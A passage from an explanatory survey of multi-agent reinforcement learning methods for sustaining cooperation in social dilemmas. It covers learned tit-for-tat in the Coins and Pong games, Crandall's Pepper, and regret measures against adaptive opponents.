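The method requires selfish training to converge to a punishing policy. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that it may not. In the keep-or-send game, for example, value iteration cycles. Training the cooperative policy is easier because it is equivalent to having one learner control both players.

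Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner does best to cooperate if, in every state, its value under cooperation exceeds its value under permanent punishment by more than its largest possible debit divided by γ. In the running dilemma this means 2/(1 − γ) > 1/γ, so γ must be above 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger. They assume that the selfish policies remain an equilibrium when the players use them for only a limited time, and that the players agree on how to cooperate and divide the gains.

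They tested the method with neural networks in two games. In Coins, two players move around a five-by-five grid. A player gets 1 point for every coin they pick up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table shows average results over 1,000 matches for each pair of strategies.

| Strategy in Coins | Score against itself | Score against a defector, compared with defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
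|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Learned tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Learned tit-for-tat was the only strategy that made cooperation worthwhile for the partner. The results were similar in a version of the video game Pong in which the player who scored gained 1 and the opponent lost 2. Grim trigger, which Lerer and Peysakhovich adapted from FolkEgal, behaved almost exactly like always defecting. It treated any departure from its own version of cooperation as defection, even if the partner gained nothing, so it soon began to punish forever. Measuring the partner's gain avoids these mistaken punishments.

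The method also influences players who are still learning. In Coins, selfish learners learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but they learned to cooperate with a partner that used the learned tit-for-tat strategy, and both players earned more. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat this in Pong because training was unstable.

The debit requires the player to see its partner's actions and know the partner's rewards. A follow-up, *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), covers games in which players have less information. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a graph-based tit-for-tat for cases where players cannot simply return favours to each other, for example because each can help only the next player in a circle.

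### Pepper

Pepper, the method in Crandall's *Just Add Pepper* (2012), does not need the other player's rewards or a separate cooperative policy. It takes an existing algorithm that learns to cooperate in repeated one-state games and runs a separate copy in every state of a Markov game. Each copy gets a payoff table of current rewards plus estimated future rewards.

Future rewards depend on what the players will learn in later states, so they are hard to estimate. If an estimate is too low, a player may give up on cooperation before it has had time to work. Pepper therefore starts with an optimistic estimate and gradually replaces it with the average observed in play. If the optimistic estimate is 7, the observed average is 5 and the weight on optimism has fallen to 0.75, the combined estimate is 6.5. The weight falls to zero over 1,000 visits to the state, but returns to 1 whenever the state's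 payoff estimates fall further.

Crandall tested Pepper in a grid game in which two players try to leave through one of four gates in as few moves as possible. Heading for the nearest gate amounts to defecting. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and the other player gets 1. Pepper did best when combined with M-Qubed, an algorithm that remembers the last joint action in each state, starts with the highest possible Q-values, and switches to guaranteeing its security value if its losses grow too large. This combination learned to cooperate with a copy of itself, averaging 5 while ordinary Q-learners averaged 2.15, and learned to defect against a player who always defected. It also had the highest average score in a tournament of 12 algorithms, although it learned very slowly.

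None of the learners cooperated consistently with tit-for-tat. M-Qubed averaged 3.86 against it, when full cooperation would have earned 5. According to Crandall, this happened because each copy of the algorithm remembers only what happened on earlier visits to its own state, but this tit-for-tat player responded to which gate the learner had used in the previous round. The learner could not connect a choice in one state with a punishment that began in another. Memory therefore helps a learner in a Markov game only if it includes the events the other player reacts to.

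### Learning against opponents who react

The no-regret learners of the previous section have a related problem, because their measure of regret assumes that the opponent would have acted the same whatever the player did. If two tit-for-tat players cooperate for 100 rounds in the running dilemma, each gets 300. Always defecting against the same 100 acts of cooperation would have earned 400, so each has a regret of 100. But a tit-for-tat opponent would have started defecting in the second round, and the total would have been 4 + 99 = 103.

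*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of regret that accounts for such reactions. In this example, a player could have improved on 300 only by defecting in the last round, for a total of 301, so its regret is 1. Keeping this kind of regret low is harder because one early action can change everything that follows. Liu and colleagues prove that it is impossible without limits on the players' memories and on how much the alternative strategies vary over time. Under further conditions, their algorithms keep this regret low, and players who all use them can learn certain subgame-perfect equilibria of the repeated game.

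In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study players of Markov games who learn action values and, more slowly, adjust their action probabilities, with a bonus for keeping their choices varied. One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' actions also affect whether the environment prospers. Without exploration, the players may settle on defection or cooperation, depending on where they start. Moderate exploration weakens strong habits of defection, which helps to preserve the prosperous environment and makes cooperation more valuable. If the players care enough about the future, they can then reach cooperation from every starting point. Their strategies depend only on the state, so the condition of the environment takes the place of the memory of past actions used in the repeated dilemma.
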